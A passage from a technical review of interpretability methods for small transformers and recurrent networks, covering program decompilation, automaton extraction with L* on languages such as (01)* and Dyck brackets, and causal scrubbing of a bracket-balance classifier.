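A function of several vectors is hard to read, so the method tries to replace each MLP with a sum of newly trained MLPs that take one variable each. This usually works, and 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input.

It fails for the language (aa)*, which contains the strings with an even number of a's. The network's positions start from a random offset, so the position number alone doesn't show how many a's there have been. The extracted program uses attention to fetch the position of the start symbol, and its MLP compares this with the current position. The string may end if both numbers are even or both are odd. Suppose the MLP split into f(current) + g(start), with a positive total meaning that the string may end. Then:

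f(even) + g(even) > 0 and f(odd) + g(odd) > 0
f(even) + g(odd) < 0 and f(odd) + g(even) < 0

The two sums in each line add up to the same total, which can't be both positive and negative, so the program has to keep an MLP with two inputs.

The last step replaces matrices and MLPs with named operations from a library. For example, `k==q` selects positions whose key equals the query, `k==q-1` selects the previous position, and "harden" keeps only the largest entry of a vector. Huang and colleagues accept a named matrix if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. Where no named matrix fits, they push the entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. For this they use the original task loss, which rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the network. The program could therefore stop reproducing the network's mistakes, although they halt the process if match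 accuracy falls too far.

These thresholds are relative, so a program can finish with match accuracy below 90%. One of the two published counting programs fell from 94% to 86%, and one for a task with three interleaved majorities fell from 92% to 80%, but average match accuracy stayed at 95% through this step.

The library covered 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. For the rest, a person has to work out the rule from a matrix or from samples of an MLP's inputs and outputs.

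### Copying a string of distinct symbols

Every matrix in the program for copying a string without repeated symbols has a name. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = constant preference for the end symbol
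7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

For the input 7 3 9 followed by a separator, line 1 selects the previous position and line 2 copies its symbol, so a1 is 7 at the 3 and 3 at the 9. Line 3 searches for a position where a1 equals the current symbol, which means a position right after an earlier copy of that symbol. Line 4 fetches the symbol at that position, and line 5 turns it into the prediction. Line 6 matters only when there is nothing left to copy.

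| Current symbol | What lines 3 and 4 find | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The first symbol, by a special rule | 7 |
| 7 | The symbol that followed 7 | 3 |
| 3 | The symbol that followed 3 | 9 |
| 9 | No further symbol | End |

The program needs two layers because line 3 uses the result of line 2. This two-step pattern is called an induction head, and researchers have also found it in language models. The program fails if a symbol repeats. In 7 3 9 3 5, both 9 and 5 follow a 3, so line 4 would return a mixture of the two.

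For strings that may repeat symbols but not adjacent pairs of symbols, one network's program matches on the last two symbols instead. Counting its nine lines makes the program look simpler than it is, because one of its variables has an entry for every combination of three symbols. With 16 symbols, that makes 4,096 entries, so the matrix in a single *select* has more than 16 million. Huang and colleagues could print only a corner of it.

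### Brackets nested up to four deep

The program for the Dyck language of depth four has one attention operation and one MLP. With more descriptive variable names, it is:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
3. logits  = project(allowed, op=(inp==out))
4. output  = sigmoid(logits)
```

With no selectors, line 1 gives every position the same weight, so *shares* holds the proportion of each symbol so far, including the start symbol. Line 2 does the rest. From samples of its inputs and outputs, Huang and colleagues conclude that it applies three rules:

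- a may come next if share of a − share of b < 4 × share of start
- b may come next if share of a > share of b
- the string may end if share of a = share of b

The start symbol occurs exactly once, so depth can be measured in units of its share. Multiplying the first rule by the number of symbols gives (number of a's) − (number of b's) < 4, which is the original depth limit.

| Prefix | Start | a | b | May a follow? | May b follow? | May it end? |
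|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | Yes: 1/4 < 4/4 | Yes: 2/4 > 1/4 | No: 2/4 ≠ 1/4 |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | No: 4/5 is not below 4/5 | Yes: 4/5 > 0 | No: 4/5 ≠ 0 |

Gao and colleagues' sparse network also averaged its opening brackets, but its circuit compared the average with a fixed threshold and failed on long lists. Here the threshold shrinks along with the shares, but so do the differences that the MLP has to detect. After 150 brackets, one bracket is less than 0.7% of the total. This network still got 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols entirely right.

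The three rules are an interpretation of line 2, not a formula the method extracted, but they would be easy to check. The input to line 2 depends only on the numbers of a's and b's. Valid prefixes of up to 150 brackets allow only 374 combinations of these numbers, so a researcher could test the rules on all of them, even though the number of possible strings is enormous.

The network for depth two learned a more complicated variant. Its head weights a and b unequally, so the average no longer gives their true shares, and the program needs nine lines to compensate. The program still matched the network on every sampled string.

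### What 90% match accuracy allows

Match accuracy requires agreement at every scored position, so a given score is stricter when more positions are scored. If each string has 150 scored positions and the program errs independently at each with probability e, it matches on (1 − e)¹⁵⁰ of strings. Reaching 90% then requires an error rate of about 0.07% per position. The most-frequent-symbol task scores only one position, so the program can be wrong 10% of the time and still reach 90%.

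Errors may also depend on length. On most tasks the string lengths are spread evenly up to 150, so a program that matched on every string of up to 135 symbols and failed on all longer ones would also score about 90% and pass.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For each task they tried every combination of three depths, three numbers of heads, three widths, two learning rates and two dropout rates, which makes 108, and kept the network that did best on long strings. They say that a network generalises if it gets at least 90% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols right. The results for the 11 algorithmic tasks were:

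| Task | Example | Right at 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | cabcc → c | 99.7% | Yes |
| Most frequent bit | 101 → 1 | 100.0% | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | 101101011 → 101 | 97.9% | Yes |
| Sorting | 14 23 6 9 → 6 9 14 23 | 100.0% | Yes |
| Counting | 3 6 → 3 4 5 6 | 99.3% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 3 9 → 7 3 9 | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying in reverse | 7 3 9 → 9 3 7 | 99.6% | Yes |
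| Copying, no repeated pair | 3 7 3 9 → 3 7 3 9 | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copying any string of two symbols | abba → abba | 0.0% | No |
| Parity | 10010 → 0 | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 101 + 11 → 1000 | 0.0% | No |

The sorting program has five lines. At each step, its head attends to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and its MLP selects the strongest candidate. This method differs from the counting method that Weiss and colleagues inferred for their one-layer networks.

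The 17 formal languages gave a less tidy result:

| Outcome | Languages |
|---|---|
| Generalised and decompiled (9) | 1\*; (10)\*; 0\*1\*0\*1\*; (aa)\*; a+b+c+d+e+; {a,b}\*d{b,c}\*; Dyck with depth 2, 4 and 12 |
| Generalised but not decompiled (5) | Strings without 000; (aaaa)\*; (abab)\*; {0,1,2}\*02\*; Dyck with depth 3 |
| Neither (3) | Three other languages over 0 and 1, with 88.3%, 21.6% and 2.3% right at 101–150 |

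Three of the nine successes provide little evidence about attention because their programs don't use it. In 1\*, the set of allowed next symbols never changes, so the program is a constant. In (10)\* and a+b+c+d+e+, the current symbol determines which symbols can come next, so each program is a small table.

### The network or the method?

A network can fail to decompile because it contains no short program or because the method can't find the one it contains. The success rule makes the first explanation hard to establish. Match accuracy is measured on strings of up to 150 symbols, and about two thirds of these are longer than any in training. If a network gets the longer strings wrong, its program has to make the same mistakes, which may follow no simple rule.

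Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but poor on the longest strings. When the researchers required a match only on strings of up to 50 symbols, three of the six passed the layer-norm and component-pruning stage. The other three still had a match accuracy near zero, so mistakes on long strings can't fully explain the failure.

The linear layer-norm assumption was the obstacle for the five languages in the middle row of the table. Restoring the original normalisation didn't solve the problem, because most networks that had failed the assumption still needed a large share of their edges. But short programs exist for at least two of these languages. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program would make it work for Dyck of depth three, and the method for (aa)\* would work for (aaaa)\* if the MLP checked for a multiple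 of four. The networks trained on these two languages were right on every string tested. They may have learned a different algorithm, or a similar one that relies on the division in layer normalisation.

The paper replies that the assumption tends to fail only where a network has no short program, and that failure on networks that don't generalise is a finding about transformers, not a fault of the method. This may be true, but the evidence that a network has no short program also comes from decompilation, so the argument is partly circular. Avoiding the circularity would require a separate test of the network's internal steps.

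Even the successful programs may work differently from the full network, because pruning trains the replacement constants, the layer-norm constants and the split MLPs. Drori's pronoun circuits showed that pruning can have this effect. Match accuracy compares only outputs, so it wouldn't reveal the difference. The theorem doesn't rule it out either, since it guarantees an internal match only for the program before pruning.

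One result suggests that the method does more than fit a program to the network's outputs. Shortly before the end of training, a network trained to copy strings of distinct symbols got 99.9% of strings right up to length 50, 99.2% from 51 to 100, and 81.0% from 101 to 150. A perfect copying program would agree with this checkpoint on about 93% of strings, which is enough to pass. But the method failed on the checkpoint and succeeded on the finished network. If it were only fitting outputs, it should have found a passing program for both.

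### Short programs and length generalisation

The algorithmic results fit the conjecture very well. Huang and colleagues examined the best networks, others with different settings, and checkpoints from two training runs, 31 in all. All 13 that generalised could be decompiled, and none of the other 18 could. Several tasks had networks in both groups, and differences between tasks can't explain those contrasts. For reverse copying, a two-layer network with one head generalised and could be decompiled, but neither was true of one with four heads.

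The match was looser when they trained ten networks per task from different random seeds, with the settings held fixed:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
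| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 decompiled, but at least three in each group were not in the other. Networks that generalised were still clearly more likely to decompile, though the first set had split perfectly and this one did not.

The choice of networks also limits the evidence. For each task, the headline network is the best of 108 combinations, ranked by accuracy on the same long strings that define generalisation. The results therefore show that some network for each of the eight tasks generalises and contains a short program, but not that a network trained on a task with a short program will usually generalise, which is closer to what the conjecture claims. Counting, for example, has a short program, but only one in ten networks trained with the settings in the table learned to generalise.

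Selection makes the three failures more informative in one way, since none of the 108 combinations was enough. But two of those networks hadn't learned their tasks properly even at the training lengths, where the parity network still made some mistakes and the addition network got half the strings wrong. This may explain why they couldn't be decompiled better than length does.

Decompilation failed for the language {0,1,2}\*02\*, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, even though the network was right on every string tested, up to length 150. The failure is consistent with the theory, which predicts that this language has no program in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting in which researchers have stated much of the theory of length generalisation. (Under certain restrictions, including rounded values and no use of *pos*, D-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP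 programs.) The perfect test score was misleading, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the test strings were too easy: they varied in length but weren't chosen to be especially difficult.

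## Recovering an automaton by querying the network

Decompiling needs access to every weight, and it failed on parity and on several languages that the networks handled perfectly. Another approach is to run the network on chosen strings, record its outputs, and build the smallest state machine that fits them. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L\*, in 1987 for learning automata in general. The versions for neural networks also use some activations, but only to decide which strings to try next.

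### Finite automata and Moore machines

A finite automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the string. A Moore machine works the same way but outputs the label of each state it reaches. If the only labels are "accept" and "reject", it is an ordinary automaton.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use Moore machines because several common training tasks amount to labelling the states of one automaton in different ways. Take the language (01)\*, which is the depth-one Dyck language with 0 for "open" and 1 for "close". Its automaton has three states:

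| State | Example strings | Membership | Allowed next | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | empty, 01, 0101 | accept | 0 or end | A |
| B | 0, 010 | reject | 1 | B |
| C | 1, 00, 011 | reject | nothing | C |

C is the reject state, also called the garbage state. Once a string reaches C, no continuation can make it valid.

### L\* by hand on (01)\*

L\* is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) sets out. Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when no continuation, added to both, gives one string in the language and one outside it. For example, 0 and 1 are both outside (01)\*, but adding a 1 to each gives 01, which is in the language, and 11, which is not, so 0 and 1 need different states.

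The algorithm uses membership queries to check whether a string is in the language, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton classifies every string correctly. An equivalence query returns either "yes" or a counterexample.

L\* keeps the answers in an observation table. The rows are a set S of prefixes together with all their one-symbol extensions, and the columns are a set E of suffixes. Each entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. Before proposing an automaton, L\* makes sure that the table is:

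- **Closed.** Every extension has the same row as some prefix in S. If one doesn't, a transition would lead to a missing state, so L\* adds that extension to S.
- **Consistent.** If two prefixes in S have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives two strings whose rows also match. If it doesn't, L\* adds a suffix to E that separates the two prefixes.

Each distinct row among the prefixes in S then becomes a state. On (01)\* the run goes as follows:

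1. S and E start with only the empty string, whose entry is 1. The extensions 0 and 1 both have the entry 0, so the table isn't closed, and L\* adds 0 to S.
2. The new extensions are 00, with the entry 0, and 01, with the entry 1. The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives an automaton with two states. Either symbol leads from the accepting state to the other one, where a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back.
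3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 11, which this automaton wrongly accepts. L\* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to S.
4. The prefixes 0 and 1 have the same row, but 01 and 11 don't, so the table isn't consistent. L\* adds the suffix 1 to E.

The table is then closed and consistent again:

| Prefix | Alone | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty (in S) | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 (in S) | 0 | 1 | B |
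| 1 (in S) | 0 | 0 | C |
| 11 (in S) | 0 | 0 | C |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 00, 10, 110, 111 | 0 | 0 | C |

```
start ---> [A] -----0----> (B)
            |  <----1-----  |
            |               |
            1               0
            |               |
            +----> (C) <----+

[A] accepts. From C, both 0 and 1 lead back to C.
```

The next equivalence query succeeds, and the run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries in total. With either of the other labellings, the three states would already have different labels, so L\* would find the right machine without a counterexample.

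### Equivalence queries for a recurrent network

When a neural network answers the queries, a membership query is a single run of the network. An equivalence query can't be answered exactly, because that would mean comparing the automaton with the network on infinitely many strings. Testing a random sample of strings is a weak substitute when one answer is rare. For example, very few random strings of letters and brackets contain deep, correctly balanced nesting, so an automaton that handles only shallow nesting will seem to agree with the network.

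Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better substitute four years before they introduced RASP. They divide the space of the recurrent network's internal vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, taking its transitions from one sample vector. This gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L\*. If both describe the network, they must agree with each other. The procedure explores them in parallel, starting from the shortest strings, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

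- The L\* automaton and the network classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample.
- Two strings fall in the same region but reach different states of the L\* automaton. Some suffix separates those states, so the procedure runs the network on both strings with the suffix attached. If the L\* automaton is wrong about either, that longer string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region is too coarse, and a support vector machine (a classifier that fits a boundary between groups of points) splits it.

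Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself has classified the string. But as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. Suppose the network's vectors for 0 and 1 in the run above fall in the same region. The search continues only from the first string to reach a region, so it tries 00 and 01 but never 11, and accepts the two-state automaton. To make this less likely, the first split cuts the space along up to ten dimensions, producing up to 1,024 regions.

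Given two recurrent networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters, the method produced automata within 400 seconds that handled nesting up to eight levels deep, compared with two and three levels when random sampling was used to answer the equivalence queries. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

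Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but wrongly accepted "25.net". The method therefore showed that the network had learned the wrong language, but it did not recover the language the network had learned. Extraction never finished, and a 134-state automaton produced partway through classified the training strings with close to chance accuracy.

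### The same method on transformers

Adriaensen and Maene replace a recurrent network's internal vector with the transformer's activations just before the unembedding. To follow a transition, their procedure runs the transformer again on the longer string and checks which region the new vector falls in. L\* works as before, except that the table holds labels instead of 0s and 1s.

The regions mean less in a transformer than in a recurrent network. If two strings leave a recurrent network with the same vector, it must give the same output for both after any continuation, because the vector is all it carries forward. A transformer can also attend to the earlier symbols, so it could have the same final vector for 0 and 1, both of which it should reject, and still classify 01 and 11 correctly. Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer must simulate a state if it recognises a regular language.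 The vector before the output is certain to encode that state only if the task is to name it, as it was in their main experiment.

They trained one-layer transformers of width 16, with four heads, on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols. Two of the languages describe a walk along a row of squares, where 0 and 1 are steps in opposite directions and a step off the end has no effect. The 2024 results, averaged over three runs, were:

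| Language | Network right at last ten positions | Positions before first mistake (maximum 101) | Target machine recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100.0% | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| (01)\* | 99.6% | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth two | 100.0% | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Walk on two squares | 100.0% | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Walk on three squares | 95.0% | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
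| Parity | 45.8% | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. However, it can also recover the correct machine when the transformer hasn't learned the language. Two of the three extractions from parity networks returned the correct parity machine, even though the networks were at chance near the end of the test strings. The search starts with short strings, where the networks were usually right, and it can stop before it reaches any that they get wrong. Two of the extractions finished within a quarter of a second. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the parity networks at only 49.6% of the last ten positions.

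The depth-two bracket networks also made mistakes that the recovered machine doesn't reproduce. Their outputs were correct at the end of the strings, but their first error came after only 45 positions on average.

### Extracting from an imitator

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, regard transformers as having no state at all, so they train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extract from that instead. (This is a different group from the one that built the Discrete Transformer.) Their transformers are in the style of BERT, a model that reads the whole string at once, and summarise it in a vector at a special position. The training loss for the imitator is

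loss = cross-entropy with the transformer's answers + α × distance between the transformer's summary vector and the imitator's final state

where α balances the two terms. They then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the imitator.

During extraction, all the queries go to the imitator and none to the transformer. The regions divide the imitator's vectors, and the transitions between them are the imitator's own. Training compares the two networks only at the end of each string, so it doesn't make the transformer go through the imitator's intermediate states. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton is aligned with the imitator, not the transformer. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the state transitions a simulation. Their results for BERT include:

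| Language | Transformer correct | Imitator agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (abab)\* | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Brackets, depth four | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Binary multiples of three | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity row is hard to explain. If these rates all come from the same strings, the automaton disagrees with the imitator on about half of them, even though it came from the imitator. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer and the automaton happened to do the same. In any case, the 99.6% is not evidence that the two-step method worked.

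For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the automata had around 30 states, though fewer than ten are normally enough for the language itself. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers memorised patterns. But L\* cannot handle noisy answers, and each inconsistent answer can add states, so some of the extra states may come from the imitator's errors.

### Two flaws in training studies

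Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to check common ways of training and scoring networks. Some studies train only on valid strings. Since the network makes a prediction at every position, it learns from every prefix of these strings, but no prefix of a valid string ever reaches the reject state. When they trained on valid strings alone and included invalid ones in the test, the results changed for languages that have a reject state:

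| Language | Network right at last ten positions | Extracted machine agrees with network |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Starts with 1 | 41.7% | 100.0% |
| (01)\* | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Walk on two squares (no reject state) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For the first three languages, the extracted machines were the target machines without the reject state. The machine for "only 1s" has a single state, so it accepts every string.

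The usual score, sequence accuracy, can hide this problem. It applies to networks that predict the allowed next symbols, and it counts a string as rejected if the predictions rule out any of its symbols or its ending. Suppose a network trained on (01)\* has no state C and treats an illegal symbol as having no effect. On the string 101, its predictions would be:

| Prefix read | Correct prediction | Network's prediction |
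|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 or end | 0 or end |
| 1 | nothing | 0 or end |
| 10 | nothing | 1 |
| 101 | nothing | 0 or end |

The first prediction rules out the opening 1, so the string counts as rejected and the three wrong predictions make no difference. The same happens with every invalid string, so the network gets a perfect score. But its final prediction would allow 101 to end, and a direct test of membership would reveal the mistake.

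The network recognises (01)\* if something else stops reading at the first illegal symbol, but by itself it computes a different language. Huang and colleagues' program for brackets of depth four has the same limitation. After the string ba, the shares of a and b are equal, so its rule allows the string to end, although no valid string starts with b. They trained their network only on valid strings, so this doesn't count against the program on that task.

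Extraction can also miss a network's mistakes. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, study an extension of L\* that handles brackets nested to any depth, and answer its equivalence queries by random sampling. The original version of the algorithm fills in "reject" for every badly formed string without running the network. On a transformer trained on brackets, it recovered the correct two-rule grammar. When da Silva and Yovine ran the network on the badly formed strings instead, it accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 that the algorithm tried. Those strings weren't a random sample, so this proportion isn't an error rate, but even one accepted string shows that the network doesn't compute the bracket language.

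### Sequential automata and parallel attention

An automaton that passes tests on long strings and on invalid ones supports a claim about which language the network computes. This is behavioural agreement, not causal correspondence, and it leaves open how attention produces the answers. The transformer need not go through the automaton's states in order. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a construction that computes any automaton's answer by combining symbols in a tree. For (01)\*, each symbol stands for a table of moves:

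| Read | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | C | C |
| 1 | C | A | C |
| 01 | A | C | C |

The last row combines the two above it. A transformer can combine neighbouring pairs in one round, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This tree of combinations processes eight symbols in three rounds instead of eight steps, and no part of it needs to hold the state after the third symbol. Huang and colleagues' bracket program compares averages instead of using either method. Networks that give the same answers have the same smallest automaton, whichever of these methods they use.

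Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write a single attention layer as a recurrence that keeps running totals as it goes through the string. This recurrence doesn't work like an automaton, because the totals depend on the query from the last position and the calculation has to start again for each new position. They then approximate the layer's output with a weighted automaton, which has numbers on its transitions, using a table of outputs for every pairing of a prefix and a suffix up to a chosen length. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, the table has over four million entries.

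Finding state-like clusters in the activations doesn't show that the network learned those states, either. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, grouped their activations into four clusters, and estimated the transitions between clusters. In the easiest setting, the estimates had an average KL divergence of 0.114 from the true transition probabilities, compared with 0.379 when the cluster labels were shuffled. Untrained transformers did almost as well as trained ones, at 0.120, so most of the apparent state structure was present before training.

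Conversely, one transformer in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) predicted a permissible next symbol 98.3% of the time, but its activations for different automaton states were mixed together.

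## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping activations

Pruned graphs, programs and automata can reproduce a network's answers without following the same steps. To test whether the steps match, a researcher can state what each component of the network represents, then swap its activations between inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent. If the interpretation is right, the swaps should not make the network perform worse.

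*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general procedure. Redwood's researchers tried it on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of the network drawn as a graph, an interpretation drawn as a smaller graph, and a correspondence between the two. The correspondence says which component matches which node, but not how to translate an activation into a value. It implies only that if two strings give a node the same value, the matching component's activations on those strings are interchangeable. The test goes as follows:

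1. Draw a reference string from the dataset.
2. Split the network into separate paths, so that each component has its own copy of everything that feeds into it and can receive its own input string.
3. Working back from the output, give each component in the hypothesis a random string that agrees with the reference on that component's feature.
4. Give random strings to the parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant.
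5. Run the network on this mixture and compare its answer with the correct label for the reference string.

The researchers repeat this for many reference strings and average the loss. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the answer, but it makes as many as the hypothesis allows in a single run. Interchange accuracy also covers swaps that should change the answer.

### The bracket classifier

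The network has three layers with two heads each and reads up to 40 brackets. It has no causal mask, so each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. It outputs its answer at a start marker before the first bracket. It is 99.99% accurate on the random strings in the study. Redwood's researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

They had already studied the network by hand and believed that it works with proportions. Let p(i) be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

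- **Count test:** p(1) = 1/2, so the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- **Horizon test:** p(i) ≤ 1/2 at every position, so no opening bracket stays unclosed.

| String | p(1), p(2), ... | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
|)) | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | fail | pass |
|)( | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |
| )( | 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |

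In the proposed algorithm, head 0.0 computes the shares by attending about equally to its own position and all later ones. The MLPs in the first two layers turn the shares into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test from the first bracket to the start marker, while head 2.1 collects the results of the horizon test from every position.

The first formal hypothesis covered only the last step: heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, head 2.1 reports the horizon test, and nothing else contributes directly to the answer. For the reference string (()), the procedure might draw these replacements:

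| Part of the network | Must agree with (()) on | String it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Count test | )( |
| Head 2.0 | Count test |)( |
| Head 2.1 | Horizon test |)) |
| Everything else | Nothing | (((( |

None of these strings is balanced. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced", because each of the three heads receives a string that passes that head's test.

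### From 88% to 93% to 72%

The loss for one string is −ln(probability given to the correct answer), measured in nats. To make the average easier to read, the researchers convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − intact loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The shuffled loss is what the network scores when its answers are compared with randomly reordered labels. The main results were:

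| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A. Two heads report the count test, one the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. A, with a check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C. B, with the count result traced back to head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D. C, with the share stored along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
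| E. B, with a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| F. E, with corrected shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| G. D and F together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Hypothesis B corrects the mistake shown in the example above by requiring swaps to preserve whether the first bracket opens as well. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to this feature, so giving one of them the string )( pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". With the added requirement, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

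The 88% for hypothesis A did not reveal that the hypothesis had the wrong feature. Every balanced string passes the count test and also starts with an opening bracket, so a swap that preserves the count often preserves the true feature too. If two features agreed on every string in the dataset, no swap could distinguish them, just as palindromes could not reveal that the parity network was mislabelled.

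Under hypothesis C, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0's output at the first bracket and from the embedding there. As a check, the researchers also replaced head 0.0's output with its value on a random string. This recovered 84%, compared with 88% for hypothesis C. The drop suggests that the head matters, but it is small for a component that supposedly does all the counting.

Hypothesis D describes how head 0.0 stores the share. Each opening bracket contributes nearly the same vector, h, and each closing bracket contributes nearly the opposite one. The average is then

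p h + (1 − p)(−h) = (2p − 1) h

so the share determines how far the output lies along a single direction. The researchers swapped whatever this formula left out between random strings, and the loss hardly changed. The remainder therefore carries little that the count heads need.

This test is harder for hypothesis E to pass because head 2.1 now receives a different string for every position. One sign of imbalance anywhere is enough to make the head push the prediction toward "unbalanced". If each draw had a 2% chance of containing such a sign, 40 draws would include at least one 55% of the time. Nearly all the loss here comes from balanced strings, whose average loss is 3.61.

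Hypothesis F corrects the shares of opening brackets to account for how head 0.0 weights positions. The head gives some attention to earlier positions, so its output mixes the share before position i with the share from i onwards. The corrected horizon test uses this mixture and sometimes gives a different result, but the two versions still agree on whether each string is balanced. If a string passes the count test, one part can have more than half opening brackets only if the other has less than half. The head gives each later position more weight than each earlier one, so the mixture exceeds one half exactly when the later share does. A string that fails the count test is unbalanced regardless of the horizon test's result.

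Two interpretations with identical outputs scored 77% and 84% because they assign different values to the intermediate steps. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* states in a heading that causal scrubbing cannot separate hypotheses with the same outputs. A commenter on the post points out that this depends on how many steps the hypothesis includes. A one-step account of sorting fits any network that sorts, but an account that breaks quicksort into several nodes should fail on a network that uses merge sort.

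Hypothesis G combines the two branches and mixes activations from up to 51 strings. Its loss is almost exactly the sum of the losses for D and F. The researchers knew of some gaps in it. For example, head 2.0 is supposed to check the count and the first bracket, but it also pushes the output towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. There was also some evidence that head 1.1, which the hypothesis ignores, detects certain horizon failures.

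### A better score for a worse reason

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposes that the scrubbed loss should ideally reflect how accurate the hypothesis is. One variant of hypothesis E broke this rule. It added the claim that only the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLPs matter in head 2.1's input. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it should normally recover less of the loss, but this one raised the loss recovered from 77% to 84%.

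The gain came from the sampling. The variant allows each term to come from a different string, so the other terms can dilute an accidental sign of imbalance that would stay intact if all the terms came from the same string. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate. The variant also permits drawing all the terms from the same string, and an adversary who insisted on this would bring the score back to 77%.

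The score can also rise when a hypothesis leaves out a component that makes the right answer less likely. Ablation searches that select for a high logit difference have the same weakness.

### A constant guess would score 87%

Loss recovered also depends on the baseline that counts as 0%, and shuffled labels are a very weak one. If a share q of the strings is balanced, a near-perfect network's outputs match about q² + (1 − q)² of the shuffled labels. Setting this equal to 0.61 gives q = 0.27, close to the 26% that the researchers report. The other 39% of labels differ from the network's outputs, and each adds about 11 nats to the total loss because the network gives it a probability of only about 1 in 60,000.

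Now consider a model that ignores the brackets and always says that the string has a 26% chance of being balanced. Its loss is

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.57

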